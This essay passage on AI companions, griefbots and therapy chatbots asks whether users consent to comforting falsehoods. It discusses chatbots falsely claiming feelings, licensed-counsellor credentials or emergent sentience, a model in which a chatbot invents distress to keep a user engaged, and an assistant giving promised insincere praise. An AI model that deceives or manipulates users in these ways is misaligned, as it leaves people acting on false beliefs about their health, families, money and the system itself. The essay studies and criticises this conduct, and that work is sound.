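The assistant could tell her that everyone who knew her father will recognize him in the lines about the ice. This is true, and it gives her some reassurance as she walks to the front. It might comfort her slightly less than a plain yes, but users who know that the assistant doesn't tell white lies can believe it when it says that something is good. For an assistant that people consult mainly for information and advice, that trust seems to matter more than the lost comfort. This is less clear for a machine whose main purpose is to keep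 a lonely person company.

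## Do users of companion systems consent to comforting falsehoods?

Owen is fifty-eight and divorced, and lives alone. Most evenings for the past year he has talked to Juno, a character on a companion system, an AI product designed for ongoing friendship, romance or emotional support. He knows that Juno is software. Tonight he mentions that his daughter hasn't answered his calls since they argued about money. During the conversation, Juno tells him, "I missed you today," then "I'm a licensed counselor, so you can trust me on this," and finally "You did nothing wrong, and she'll call by the weekend."

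Suppose that Juno has no basis for any of these remarks. Owen may believe some of them and not others, and he has not agreed to all of them. A single verdict therefore doesn't fit them all, whether it is that he has no complaint because he knew he was talking to a machine, or that the whole friendship is a deceit.

### Feelings, credentials and reassurance

A companion chatbot that tells a user "I missed you today" is claiming to have feelings. Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system could have any, but missing someone requires at least being aware that they are away, and an ordinary chatbot does nothing between messages. Krueger and Roberts (2024), in *Real Feeling and Fictional Time in Human-AI Interactions*, argue that users make believe about what their companions do while the users are away. A user who is making believe doesn't think the companion spent the day waiting, so the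 remark hasn't deceived them. They arguably invited it by choosing this kind of companion. Because they recognize such remarks as make-believe, they can also refuse them by telling the companion to stop.

Other users may take "I missed you" literally. Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Companionship*, surveyed 101 users of the companion app Replika and 101 users of ChatGPT, all of whom had spent more than three hours a week with their chatbot for at least a month. Among the Replika users, 27.7 percent believed that some AI systems were already sentient, meaning able to have good and bad experiences, compared with 8.9 percent of the ChatGPT users. These were heavy users, so we can't infer from these figures what most users think. But a user who believes that her companion can suffer may also believe that it missed her, and then she can't refuse the remark as a falsehood because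 she doesn't know it is false.

Chatbots sometimes encourage the belief that they are sentient. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes conversations in which users developed delusional beliefs. In the logs of every participant but one, the chatbot claimed to feel emotions or otherwise presented itself as sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience within its next three messages. The romantic message may not have caused the claim, since the earlier conversation could have led to both. Still, the chatbot tended to make these claims when the user had most reason to want them to be true.

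In *Artificial Intimacy*, Cooperman (2026) quotes the psychologist Sherry Turkle as saying that "whenever a program says 'I,' it's a deception." That standard seems too strict, because deception requires a false belief, and Owen doesn't form one every time Juno says "I."

Juno's claim to be a licensed counselor is more serious, because Owen can know that Juno is software and still believe it. He might suppose that a regulator has approved Juno, or that a human counselor reviews the conversations. He agreed to friendly company, but he may now follow advice he would otherwise have checked with a professional. He is like the householder who lets in a man posing as a police officer. If he had asked Juno to play a counselor in a story, the same words would have been a performative assertion, a statement that both understand is not the speaker's own view.

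When a machine claims to be human, the person talking to it may not have given any kind of consent. Natale (2021), in *Deceitful Media*, describes Google's 2018 demonstration of Duplex, a program that phoned a hair salon in a synthetic voice with humanlike pauses and hesitations. The employee took the booking believing she was talking to a person. Some critics suspected that Google had doctored the recording, but if it was genuine, she hadn't agreed to talk to a machine, let alone one that passed itself off as human.

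Juno's last remark is about Owen's life, and he may act on it. If he believes that he did nothing wrong and that his daughter will call, he probably won't write to her. He wanted support, and perhaps tact, but that doesn't mean he agreed to hear something false about his family, and he can't object to the reassurance while he believes it. Dr. Amin's lie to Walter was similar, except that she had seen the scan and Juno has heard only one side of an argument. Juno may have no assessment to misrepresent, in which case the reassurance is a guess presented as knowledge.

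Some users see this danger in other people's relationships with chatbots. One Replika user told Manoli and colleagues that he had seen people with apparent psychotic tendencies "reassured in their beliefs". Another, a 71-year-old retired social scientist, worried that an AI partner removes negotiation from a relationship: "Everything about her echoes everything from you."

### Do users knowingly take part in a fiction?

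Several philosophers hold that conversations with chatbots are a kind of make-believe. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that a chatbot's words are literally meaningless but have meaning within a game of pretence, and that we can still learn about the world from them. Tom Roberts (2026) develops the idea in *Philosophical Studies*, proposing that people talking to an AI system often imagine a partner with thoughts and experiences, as they do with a character in a novel. Unlike the novel's readers, users also help create the character and take part in the story.

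Roberts uses this to explain why people who become fond of chatbots, confide in them and take their advice still have few qualms about wiping the chatbots' memories or switching them off. It would be monstrous to treat a friend this way, but it is normal to treat a fictional character so. In his words, users know that "little is at stake, morally speaking".

Roberts makes a philosophical argument and did not survey users or run an experiment. *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt*, a report in Neuroscience News, nevertheless calls the work a study and says it shows why chatbots are popular. We need other evidence to find out whether people really think of their companions as fictional.

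If the account is right, Owen would be joining in a pretence, like the audience of *Peter Pan*. He would have no false belief about Juno's feelings, so he would need to consent only to the pretence. This would be a stronger defence of companion systems than showing that users consent to being deceived.

Manoli and colleagues also interviewed 15 Replika users and 15 ChatGPT users, for 45 to 90 minutes each. Some fit the account very well. A 52-year-old man described himself as married to his Replika, with a virtual child on the way, and took her on his phone for walks in the park. He called this world "make-believe" and said it wasn't the same as holding hands with a human. He was "not ready" to believe she really had thoughts and emotions.

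Other interviewees fit this account poorly. A 40-year-old woman backed up her Replika's conversations at least once a month because she thought she had obligations to it as a partner. A ChatGPT user who doubted that the chatbot was alive said he would still hesitate to delete the app because it would feel like "killing it". About half of the Replika users thought their companions had genuine humanlike qualities, and the rest were ambivalent. Many interviewees said the conversations felt real at the time, and that they realized only when they stopped to think that this was impossible.

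One woman's experience is evidence both for and against the view that users consent to comforting falsehoods. She asked her Replika whether, if he loved her unconditionally, he should advise her to delete the app. He replied that he wanted to go on vacation for a week or two. Heartbroken, she begged him to forgive her, then erased the conversation from his memory. Erasing it so easily suggests that she knew he was a character, but her plea suggests that she didn't relate to him as readers usually relate to a character.

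A second difficulty is that this kind of fiction has no clear boundaries. Roberts himself points out that chatbots mix the imaginary with the real, since they can discuss and give opinions on the news or the weather, and he warns that a likeable character may persuade people of falsehoods. Juno might describe an imaginary walk on the beach and then, in the same voice, tell Owen what his daughter is thinking, leaving him to work out which belongs to the story. *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI* (2025) makes a broader objection. It accepts that the account offers insights but denies that the account resolves worries about dependency, exploitation, loss of autonomy and delusion.

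People should also be able to step outside a fiction. If a frightened child asks a man in a dragon costume whether he is a real dragon, the man should take off the costume's head. One of the chatbots in the delusional conversations did roughly the opposite, writing, "This isn't standard AI behavior. This is emergence." Someone who had been happily pretending that a chatbot was conscious would then have reason to think that the pretence was over and the chatbot really was conscious, and their agreement to pretend doesn't cover being misled in this way.

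### Does knowing that it is software amount to consent?

The media scholar Simone Natale doubts that people's knowledge protects them as much as the fiction account suggests, because of what Natale calls *banal deception*. Ordinary features of a technology, such as a humanlike voice or a name, affect people through their habits of perception and social behavior, without having to convince anyone that the machine is human. For example, people wish their voice assistants good night although they know that the assistants don't sleep.

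*Digital media and the banalization of deception* (Natale, 2024) extends the idea to older media. Filmgoers see still images as continuous movement even when they know how a projector works. Natale also cites research in which people became strongly attached to Replika while well aware that it was just software.

Natale sees users as active participants in an illusion rather than passive victims. They exploit their own capacity to fall for it because it is useful or enjoyable, as when it makes a film more exciting or a voice assistant easier to live with. Natale therefore thinks we should judge the features that create such illusions by their consequences. A companion's cute appearance may be harmless until the company uses the affection it inspires to influence people's politics.

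Much of this influences users without causing a false belief, so in that sense it is not deception. Juno can relax Owen with a warm voice without telling him anything untrue. Natale would reply that a definition limited to false beliefs leaves out the most important effects. That may be so, but influence without a false belief raises a different problem about consent. Owen can knowingly agree to a voice that relaxes him, just as he can agree to an open-label placebo, because the effect does not depend on his ignorance.

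Researchers have tested the idea less than its popularity suggests. For *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025), Zhan, Xu and colleagues surveyed 220 ChatGPT users in Britain and the United States and interviewed 12 of them. The most commonly reported problems were oversimplified answers (54 percent) and outdated information (47 percent). After such an experience, 54 percent went on using ChatGPT as before, 39 percent used it less and 7 percent stopped. But the study recruited only people who said they had already received deceptive answers, so it can't show how common such answers are. An outdated answer is also very different from a friendly voice, and the survey didn't measure whether people respond socially to cues that they know are artificial.

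Zhan and colleagues drew on earlier theory, which they did not test, for the idea that people tend to assume that what they hear is true. Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026), in *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*, cite that survey as finding that language models exploit this tendency. They present no data of their own. Their main argument, which is about responsibility, is that users take part in their own deception by filling in the gaps with social expectations. They hope that users who realize this can take back some control.

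Users can take part in a deception without consenting to it. A man whose mouth waters at a picture of a burger contributes to the advertisement's effect, but he hasn't consented to it. Narwane and colleagues discuss the lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a teenager whose parents allege that ChatGPT became his main source of companionship and reinforced his suicidal thinking. They acknowledge that children are less able to resist such effects. It would be perverse to treat Raine's participation in those conversations as consent.

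There is also evidence that friendly cues don't work on everyone. For *CompanionSim*, Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) generated 2,240 artificial conversations in which a chatbot either showed a particular behavior, such as validating the user's feelings or claiming emotions, or behaved neutrally. They had 628 Americans rate the chatbots, then another 3,646 people in the United States, Britain, India and Nigeria. In both studies, people liked and trusted the companionable chatbots less than the neutral ones. But they were reading somebody else's conversation. People may respond differently to a chatbot that is talking to them, so we may learn little about Owen from these ratings.

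Knowing that Juno is software gives Owen some of the information he needs to consent, but it doesn't show that he has consented, or to what. Someone can know about a habit without agreeing to it, as in Strudler's example of the driver who sometimes drinks. If Owen has agreed to affectionate conversation, that presumably covers "I missed you." It is much harder to argue that it covers "I'll be so lonely if you go out tonight," which uses the same pretended feelings to keep him at home.

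### When it pays to misreport someone's feelings

*Sweet Little Lies* (Pahuja, Guo and Syed, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how a companion system could benefit from telling a user that she is unhappy when she isn't. The model describes an emotional support chatbot that does better the more people use it. The paper has no data from real chatbots.

Suppose Leila uses an app like this. On some evenings she is low and would benefit from talking, and on others she is fine. In the simplest version of the model, the chatbot can tell which kind of evening it is and she can't. It sends her one of two messages, "You're struggling" or "You're fine," and she decides whether to stay and talk.

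The model has two important numbers. One is *p*, the share of evenings on which she is low, which we can set at 30 percent. The other is *x*, how likely she must think it is that she is low before talking seems worth her time, which we can set at 60 percent. Pahuja and colleagues give her 1 − *x* points (here 0.4) for staying when she is low, *x* points (0.6) for leaving when she is fine, and nothing for getting it wrong. The chatbot gets a point whenever she stays. Over 100 evenings, it works like this:

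1. If the chatbot sends no messages, Leila thinks there is a 30 percent chance that she is low. That is below 60 percent, so she never stays. She scores 0.6 on each of the 70 good evenings, or 42 points.
2. If the chatbot always tells the truth, she stays on the 30 bad evenings and leaves on the 70 good ones. She scores 12 + 42 = 54.
3. The chatbot can keep her longer by adding false alarms. Suppose it says "You're struggling" on all 30 bad evenings and on 20 of the good ones. The message is then right 30 times out of 50, which is exactly 60 percent, so it is still just worth her while to believe it.
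4. She now stays on 50 evenings. She scores 12 points on the bad evenings and 30 on the 50 good evenings when she leaves, which makes 42 again.

The chatbot never lies when she is low, because telling her the truth already persuades her to stay and makes its other warnings more believable. In general, it can lie on a share *p*(1 − *x*) / ((1 − *p*)*x*) of good evenings, and she will stay on a share *p*/*x* of all evenings.

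That formula also explains why skeptical users get more honesty. If Leila needs stronger evidence before she will stay, it takes fewer false alarms to make her ignore the warnings.

| How likely she must think it is that she is low (*x*) | False alarms on 70 good evenings | Evenings she stays | Her score with no messages | Her score with false alarms | Her score with an honest chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
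| 50% | 30 | 60 | 35 | 35 | 50 |
| 60% | 20 | 50 | 42 | 42 | 54 |
| 75% | 10 | 40 | 52.5 | 52.5 | 60 |

Pahuja and colleagues conclude that the chatbot can gain from occasional lies without making the user worse off. But the table shows that this is true only in comparison with a *silent* chatbot. When *x* is 60 percent, an always-truthful chatbot would give Leila 12 more points than the lying one, whose false warnings cancel the 12 points she gains from its true ones. The paper puts the always-truthful chatbot in the same category as the silent one, although its own scoring shows that they differ.

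The result also assumes that she knows how often the chatbot lies. If she trusted it completely, it could tell her every evening that she was struggling, and she would stay all 100 times and score 12.

In a second version of the model, Leila has some sense of how she feels, which is right, say, two times out of three. The chatbot must now convince her even on evenings when she feels fine, so it can raise only 10 false alarms instead of 20, and she stays on 40 evenings. Pahuja and colleagues' formula implies only 25, which can't be right, since she still stays on all 30 bad evenings. They also say that her score doesn't change, but by their own rules it rises from 42 to 48. These slips don't affect their conclusion that people who know their own moods are harder to manipulate.

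The chatbot in this model lies to keep Leila talking, not to benefit her, so the lie isn't benevolent even if it does no harm. It isn't comforting either, since it tells a woman who is fine that she is struggling. The motive would be kind if a developer sincerely believed that everyone is better off with more conversation, but by Leila's own scores, those extra evenings are mistakes.

A user's continued use of the app doesn't show that she agrees to the lies, because nobody has offered her an honest version. In the model, she knows that two out of five warnings are false, but she still follows them because each one is just believable enough to act on.

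### When the user has dementia

Margaret, who asks every afternoon when her dead husband will be home, now has a robotic cat. It purrs when she strokes it, and she worries whether it has eaten. Owen may be pretending that Juno has feelings, but Margaret doesn't seem to be pretending. If somebody explains that the cat is a machine, she will forget by dinner.

In *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that people must delude themselves about what a robot pet is to benefit much from it, and that doing so breaches a weak duty to see the world accurately. He concluded that it is unethical to design robots that encourage the delusion. Margaret can no longer carry out that duty, so it is odd to accuse her of neglecting it. But Sparrow's criticism of the manufacturer doesn't depend on her being at fault, and it could apply to the care home too.

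In *Granny and the Robots* (2012), the robot ethicists Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey listed deception and infantilization among their concerns. They also worried that robots would replace human contact. In a 2021 article, they argued that a robot can deceive people even if nobody intends it to, and that this is wrong because of the harm it does to individuals and society. On that view, the important questions about the cat are practical, such as whether Margaret's daughter visits less often now that her mother seems content.

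The philosopher John Danaher argues in *Robot Betrayal* (2020) that it is worse for a robot to hide abilities it has than to seem to have feelings. For example, a robotic cat with a concealed microphone would be worse than one with a fake purr. This distinction is useful because families who accept the purr may never think to ask about a microphone. But it works better for people like Owen than for Margaret, who may spend an anxious night looking for cat food.

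In 2017, Wendy Moyle and colleagues published one of the largest trials of a robot pet, involving 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. One group had sessions with Paro, a robotic seal, another had the same seal with its robotic features switched off, and a third had their usual care. Residents engaged more with the working seal than with the switched-off one. On video, residents with the working seal also showed more pleasure and less agitation than those receiving usual care, but a standard rating scale showed no difference in agitation between the three groups.

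The switched-off seal is comparable to an open-label placebo. If a soft toy gives Margaret much of the same comfort, her carers have less reason to give her something that she will mistake for a living animal. The trial provides some evidence that it would, though the residents' greater interest in the working seal is evidence against it. We can learn very little from the trial about AI companions that talk.

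Margaret is no longer competent, so she can't give valid consent to the cat. Korsgaard's exception for people who can't decide for themselves may permit some deception, but Margaret's carers still need something to guide them. They can consider her earlier wishes, and her instruction that nobody should ever lie to her is a reason to try the soft toy first. They can also watch how she reacts now. If she pushes the cat away or becomes anxious about feeding it, they should take it away, even if it calms everyone else on the corridor. Someone who doesn't save money or time by using the cat should also check on her from time to time.

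Her carers can limit the deception as well. They might put the cat on her lap and talk about the cats she used to own, without telling her it is hungry. A talking companion would make this restraint much harder. If an AI system used her husband's voice to tell her he was on his way home, it might calm her every afternoon. But she would spend the rest of her life waiting for him, and she might try to go out to meet him. Her past enjoyment of a robotic cat would be a weak reason to allow this.

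### Do disclosure laws dispel the false belief?

California's Senate Bill 243, approved on October 13, 2025, is one of the first laws written for companion chatbots. It requires operators to tell users clearly that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking it was human. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot isn't human and tell them to take a break. New York requires operators to tell all users, including adults, that the chatbot isn't human at the start of a conversation and every three hours if it continues. Another California law, Assembly Bill 489, prohibits AI systems from implying that their advice comes from a licensed health professional.

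These laws address only some of Juno's falsehoods. Assembly Bill 489 targets claims like the one about being a licensed counselor. But Owen already knows that Juno is software, so a notice saying so gives him no new information. The notice also doesn't address "I missed you" or "You did nothing wrong."

The notice may not correct the false beliefs that some users do have. More than a quarter of the Replika users in Manoli and colleagues' survey thought that some AI systems were sentient, which doesn't require thinking that they are human. A user can read "This chatbot is not a person" every three hours and still believe that it loves her, just as many people believe that their dogs love them.

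The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that reminding users that a chatbot isn't human may harm them. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*, they point to several studies in which people became strongly attached to companions they knew weren't human. People may confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them, and confiding tends to make them feel closer to it. A reminder could also make an isolated person feel more alone. The researchers are especially worried about people who might think of suicide as a way to join the chatbot.

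Their article is an opinion paper, and they call for more research on when to give or withhold reminders. Anthis and colleagues cite other studies in which standard disclaimers had limited effects. Neither paper provides a good trial of the new laws. A reminder that doesn't reduce attachment hasn't necessarily failed, because attachment isn't a false belief. A notice given to the salon employee at the start of the call would have served its purpose even if she had gone on to enjoy the conversation.

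It is therefore worth telling people once that they are talking to a machine, but this is a poor substitute for asking what they want from it. An opt-in setting for humanlike traits would at least let Owen say whether he wants to hear that Juno missed him. He also needs more specific information than the laws require. If Juno told him it had heard only his side of the argument, he would have a reason to write to his daughter before the weekend.

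## Can a user ask an AI system to deceive them later?

An opt-in setting would let people like Owen decide whether a chatbot may talk as if it had feelings. Some users might go further and ask an AI system to tell them specific things that aren't true. Whether they are consenting to deception depends on what they ask for.

Suppose Hannah, an accountant, is writing a novel with the help of an AI assistant that remembers their earlier conversations. She abandoned her last two novels when friends criticized the opening chapters, and she badly wants to finish this one. She could make any of these requests:

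- "Play a famous editor who adores my book."
- "Don't tell me what you think of my drafts until the book is finished."
- "Call every draft promising until the book is finished, whatever you really think, and never mention that I asked."

If the assistant plays an editor, Hannah knows that the praise is part of a game, so the praise doesn't deceive her. If the assistant keeps its opinions to itself, she knows there may be some she wouldn't like. The assistant can continue this concealment honestly even when she asks a direct question, by reminding her of her earlier request and checking whether it still stands.

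Only the request to call every draft promising is plainly consent to deception, but the praise won't deceive her at first. For a few weeks she will remember the arrangement and learn no more from "promising" than Walter learned from Dr. Amin's good news. By the fall she may have forgotten it and believe the praise, while the assistant still has her request in its memory. A friend who made the same promise might forget it too, or reveal with a sigh that the praise was insincere.

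### Playing a part at the user's request

Assertions in role-play are performative rather than sincere, because neither side takes them as the speaker's own view. In January, Hannah understood that "promising" might not be the assistant's real assessment. If she has forgotten this by September, she will take the word as sincere, and it will no longer be performative, even though the assistant has a record of her request.

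Anthropic applies its honesty rules for Claude to sincere assertions, so role-play that a user has set up doesn't count as lying. In the blog post *Coherence, Not Conformity*, House of Solance writes that the important question is whether both parties understand what is going on. The post also describes researchers who sorted role-play by degree, from a model that takes on a character completely and never mentions being an AI to one that shows some of the character's traits while still identifying itself as an AI.

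Suppose Hannah wants to practice dialogue and asks Claude to play a murder suspect. When her detective asks the suspect whether he is a robot, he may say no. But Anthropic tells Claude never to deny being an AI to someone who asks directly and sincerely. If Hannah asks because she has begun to wonder whether a human is typing the replies, Claude has to drop the character and tell her it is an AI.

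If Hannah writes "Are you a real person?", the question could be the detective's or her own. The assistant has to judge from context, such as whether she has stopped writing in the detective's voice. When it can't tell, it should probably step out of character briefly. That might spoil a scene, but staying in character could leave her confiding in a machine she believes is human.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that instructions can come from the company, developers and users, and that a model should follow the one with the most authority when they conflict. A user who asks for a roast should generally get one, because the request has more authority than the rule against abusing people, but a hard safety limit still applies if the user asks for help making a bomb.

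In the October 2025 Model Spec, the rule against lying was also a default that explicit instructions could override, so it may have allowed Hannah's request for false praise. The request is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's stricter rule, at least once she has forgotten the arrangement. A roast is also a poor precedent, because someone who asks for insults recognizes each one as a joke and can stop the roast when one goes too far. Hannah can't do either with praise she believes.

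### Simulated people in therapy and grief

Some therapists use role-play that feels much more real than a conversation with an imaginary editor. At a Dutch company called DeepTherapy, clients talk by video to a deepfake, an AI-generated likeness of someone they know. According to Psychotherapy Networker's *Is Deepfake Therapy Out of Control?* (2025), the therapist controls the face and speaks for it in an altered voice. The therapist and client can switch back to an ordinary video call at any time.

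In one session the magazine describes, a 36-year-old woman called Jill confronted a likeness of the boss who had assaulted her when she was 15. It told her she was strong and brave and that it admired how she had rebuilt her life. Afterward she said, "He felt real to me," and added that he was no longer a man to be afraid of.

Jill's therapist didn't deceive her about whom she was talking to. The therapist Matthias Barker compares the method to the flight simulators that help people who panic on planes. It can work even when the client is fully aware that the experience isn't real, as long as it feels real enough. In this respect, the method resembles an open-label placebo.

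But a client can know that a conversation is simulated and still draw false conclusions from it. Jill's real boss may feel no remorse. If she came away thinking that he admired her and then agreed to meet him, she would be acting on a false belief that she never consented to. Her therapist could guard against this by discussing with her afterward which parts of the conversation were invented.

Hoek, Metselaar and colleagues (2025), in *Promising for patients or deeply disturbing?*, discuss using deepfakes in therapy for grief and for trauma after sexual violence. Psychotherapy Networker reports that they warn of triggers, overattachment and a blurring of reality, and would use the method only as a last resort. The trauma therapist Janina Fisher calls the method the worst idea she has heard in 44 years. However, she objects to making survivors face their attackers, which would be as much of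 a problem if everyone fully understood that the deepfake was an illusion.

Chatbots that imitate the dead, often called griefbots, lack some of these protections. *Digital Doppelgängers, Grief Bots, and Transformational Challenges* (Kelley and Blumenthal-Barby, 2025) mentions a man, Sun Kai, who talks every day to an avatar of his dead mother. Jill had a therapist to end the session and discuss it with her, but someone who uses a griefbot at home may have nobody. The grief specialist David Kessler told Psychotherapy Networker that he opposes anyone playing a dead relative, even a therapist. He worries about people who say good morning and good night to an AI version of a wife who died three years ago.

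Kessler worries that such a widower could avoid facing his wife's death even if he has no false beliefs about it. An adult is entitled to consent to a comfort that isn't good for him, but a company that sells it by the month has a reason to keep him from moving on.

A griefbot can also deceive people who understand exactly what it is. The Hastings Center's *Griefbots Are Here, Raising Questions of Privacy and Well-being* opens with a scene from *Star Trek* in which a man asks a hologram of his long-dead grandmother why her mofongo, a plantain dish, always came out better than his, even though he uses her recipe. She tells him that hers never came out well and that she ended up ordering it from a restaurant. If a real griefbot invented this story, a grandson might believe it and repeat it to his own children. He agreed to hear an imitation of her voice, but not to be told false stories about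 her life.

### Gray's "deception mode"

*AI chatbots need ‘deception mode’* (2026) describes a proposal by the bioethicist Jesse Gray, of Ghent University, that therapy chatbots show no humanlike qualities unless the user explicitly switches on a "deception mode".

The columnist who reports this wants to extend it to all chatbots by law. Companies would have to turn off simulated empathy, humor, personalized tone and any claim to have feelings. Users could turn these on, but would have to do so each time they used the chatbot. The columnist thinks users would then give informed consent before the deception began, and that the name would remind them that the warmth was only software.

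If the reminder works, though, the name is wrong, because a user who knows that "I'm here for you" comes only from software isn't deceived by it. She has switched on a pretence. Gray's supporters could reply that people don't keep such knowledge in mind for a whole conversation, as Manoli and colleagues' interviews suggest. On this view, the user consents to the risk of being deceived for a while, and the switch gives her a moment to reflect first.

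What the switch controls also matters. A gentle tone or a joke isn't a falsehood, but the column also describes an artificial delay that is closer to deception. Felicia Fang-Yi Tan and Oded Nov had 240 adults use a chatbot whose answers they delayed by two, nine or 20 seconds, regardless of the question. Participants generally preferred the slower answers because they took the delay as a sign of thought. The delay caused this false belief without any humanlike wording, and a user who switched on warmth and humor wouldn't expect it.

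A setting with several levels would let users choose more precisely. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (2026) puts a chatbot at level 3 if it claims to be humanlike, to have agency and to have a self. It can count as level 1 if it corrects users and is open about the illusion. Owen might choose a chatty voice that makes no claims to an inner life. But these levels describe a chatbot's behavior rather than its users' beliefs, so one user may be deceived at a level where another isn't.

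In *Mental Health Chatbots*, the psychologist Gauntlett-Gilbert raises an objection about professional honesty. He quotes an example from the website of Limbic, a therapy chatbot that Britain's National Health Service uses: "I understand, James. Anxiety can be incredibly challenging." The second sentence is true, but he argues that the first can't be. He calls the mixture bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning speech intended to produce an effect without concern for whether it is true. He points out that psychologists in Britain must be honest, and that the rules make no exception for untruths that patients like.

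Gray's switch partly answers this, because liking something is different from having asked for it, and patients who turn the switch on have given a permission that Limbic's users haven't. Gauntlett-Gilbert also says that untruths damage trust in whole professions, and no single patient can give permission for that. But if everyone knew that clinics' chatbots said "I understand" only to patients who had turned the switch on, it is hard to see why people would trust psychologists less.

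A switch is less useful to people who can't give valid consent. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care*, a literature review, reports that some authors think it particularly unethical to let people with dementia, delusions or psychosis mistake a chatbot for a person. These may be the users most likely to take what a chatbot says literally. A clinic would have to decide who could use the switch, and a commercial app would probably know too little about its users to decide.

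The wording beside the switch also matters. According to a post from the Uehiro Oxford Institute, valid consent would require telling every user of a "caring" chatbot that the conversation will never contain any true care or empathy. Users could only infer this from the name "deception mode". People who have to flip a switch every day will probably stop reading the wording beside it, as most of us do with cookie notices.

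According to a commentary from The Hastings Center, therapy chatbots simulate a therapeutic relationship but can't meet the ethical requirements that come with one. A patient's consent can't solve this problem. She may find a warmer voice comforting, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will call her if she misses a week.

Much of this criticism is about how to design the switch, and there are good reasons to keep the default setting. Tech Policy Press' *AI chatbots are emotionally deceptive by design* similarly suggests that chatbots could be less humanlike by default without necessarily becoming less useful. People who only wanted to know a drug's side effects would no longer get simulated sympathy, but anyone looking for company could still ask for it.

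### What a warning does to trust

A more serious worry about "deception mode" is that the label could make people doubt even the true things a chatbot tells them. An experiment with drivers gives some reason for this worry.

Self-driving cars can have displays on the outside that show other road users what the car intends to do. In *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?*, Liu, Sun and Tian (2025) studied whether such a display should ever mislead a driver for the sake of safety. They built a mathematical model of how two drivers affect each other's choices, using video of 484 encounters at an intersection in Shanghai in which one car turned left across the path of another going straight. They then imagined that the car going straight was self-driving.

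In the model, a false signal could make the encounter safer in 40 of the 484 cases, or 8.3 percent. In 28 of these, the self-driving car planned to go first but signaled that it would yield. The model predicted that the other driver would wait anyway and brake harder. This seems dangerous, since a driver who believed the signal might pull out. Liu and colleagues stress that unsuccessful deceptions must be avoided and don't recommend that carmakers use the method.

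They then tested displays on 24 licensed drivers, aged 21 to 27, in a virtual-reality simulator. Each participant turned left in front of a self-driving car under three conditions: with no display, with a display that was always truthful, and with one that followed the model and so might be false. A red arrow meant that the car wanted to go first, and a green arrow meant that it wanted to yield. The researchers had warned 12 of the drivers that the display might show false information. These are the average ratings of how much the drivers trusted it, from 0 to 10:

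| Drivers | Display always truthful | Display possibly deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| 12 not warned | 8.25 | 8.08 |
| 12 warned | 5.17 | 4.58 |

The warning lowered trust by about three points even when the display was always truthful. Because the groups were so small, the margin of error on that difference is about 1.4 points, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Whether the display could deceive made much less difference to the ratings, and Liu and colleagues conclude that people are unlikely to notice being deceived. The ratings are not enough to support that conclusion, because many of the drivers may never have seen a false signal if the display gave them as rarely as the model called for them on the real street, about one time in 12.

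The evidence that deception made driving safer is also weak. Among drivers who hadn't been warned, the average time between the two cars passing the same point was 2.80 seconds with no display, 3.27 with the truthful one and 3.40 with the possibly deceptive one. The researchers highlight six of these 12 drivers, whose average gap grew from 2.92 seconds with the truthful display to 3.59 with the other. But the group averages imply that the remaining six drivers' average gap shrank from about 3.62 seconds to 3.21.

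For the warned drivers, the two cars took longer to get through the intersection with either display than with no display. But when the display was truthful, the warned drivers left larger gaps than the unwarned drivers, perhaps because they were more careful.

Nobody asked the drivers for permission to deceive them, so the experiment tested warnings rather than consent. Still, anyone who gives permission and remembers it has, in effect, been warned. Many of the volunteers whom Martin and Katz warned never suspected the fake cream, but they didn't know which statement was false, whereas the drivers had only one arrow to doubt.

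A user in "deception mode" might start to doubt what her chatbot tells her about her medication. A label that specified what was untrue, such as "This chatbot will talk as if it had feelings", would give her less reason to doubt that information.

### Hannah asks about her job

Suppose in January Hannah tells her assistant to call every draft promising and never to mention that she asked, and it agrees. In September, nine drafts later, she writes, "I've saved enough to live on for a year. Should I quit my job and write full time?" The assistant's real assessment is that her prose is competent but the plot stalls halfway, and few publishers would take the book as it stands.

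Her permission covers remarks about the quality of her drafts that are meant to keep her writing, but not remarks about her job, her savings or her chances of selling the book. Like Tom, she can't supervise the deception, so the assistant should read her consent narrowly and owes her an honest answer about the job. Her question doesn't revoke her permission, though, since she may still want encouragement about the next draft.

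But it can't answer honestly and leave its earlier praise uncorrected. Suppose Hannah would quit her job for a one-in-five chance of selling the book and thinks that nine promising drafts give her about that. The assistant puts the chance nearer one in 50. If it gives her sound advice about savings and health insurance but doesn't mention the drafts, she may resign and risk her income because of a false belief it gave her, when she had agreed only to be wrong about a manuscript.

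The assistant should therefore set aside her instruction never to mention the request. She gave it to help herself finish the book, not to let herself mistake the praise for career advice. The assistant could say, "My comments on your drafts aren't a reliable basis for this decision, because in January you asked me to call every draft promising, whatever I thought of it. Do you want my real opinion, or would you rather decide without it?"

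The assistant should give her its opinion if she wants it. If she doesn't, she can still make a sensible decision, perhaps by asking for three months of unpaid leave instead of resigning. The assistant would then be concealing its opinion with her knowledge, which is much easier to justify than deceiving her.

Hannah might object afterward that she made the arrangement because she knew she would lose her nerve and ask for the truth, and that now she has heard about it, she may abandon a third novel. This is a good reason for the assistant not to treat every anxious question as a change of mind. If she asks on a gloomy evening whether chapter six is any good, she is asking the sort of question she foresaw, and she has permitted the assistant to answer "promising."

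But if she says she really needs an honest opinion, the permission ends, as Walter's would. When the assistant can't tell how serious she is, it should assume she means it, because she has forgotten the agreement and wouldn't know to cancel it.

The assistant would have done better not to accept the request as it stood. It could have offered to point out only what worked in each draft, which might have kept her writing without any falsehoods. Failing that, it could have insisted on answering honestly about money, work and sending the book to publishers, and on reminding her of the arrangement every few months. "Until the book is finished" is a poor end date, since many novelists never finish.

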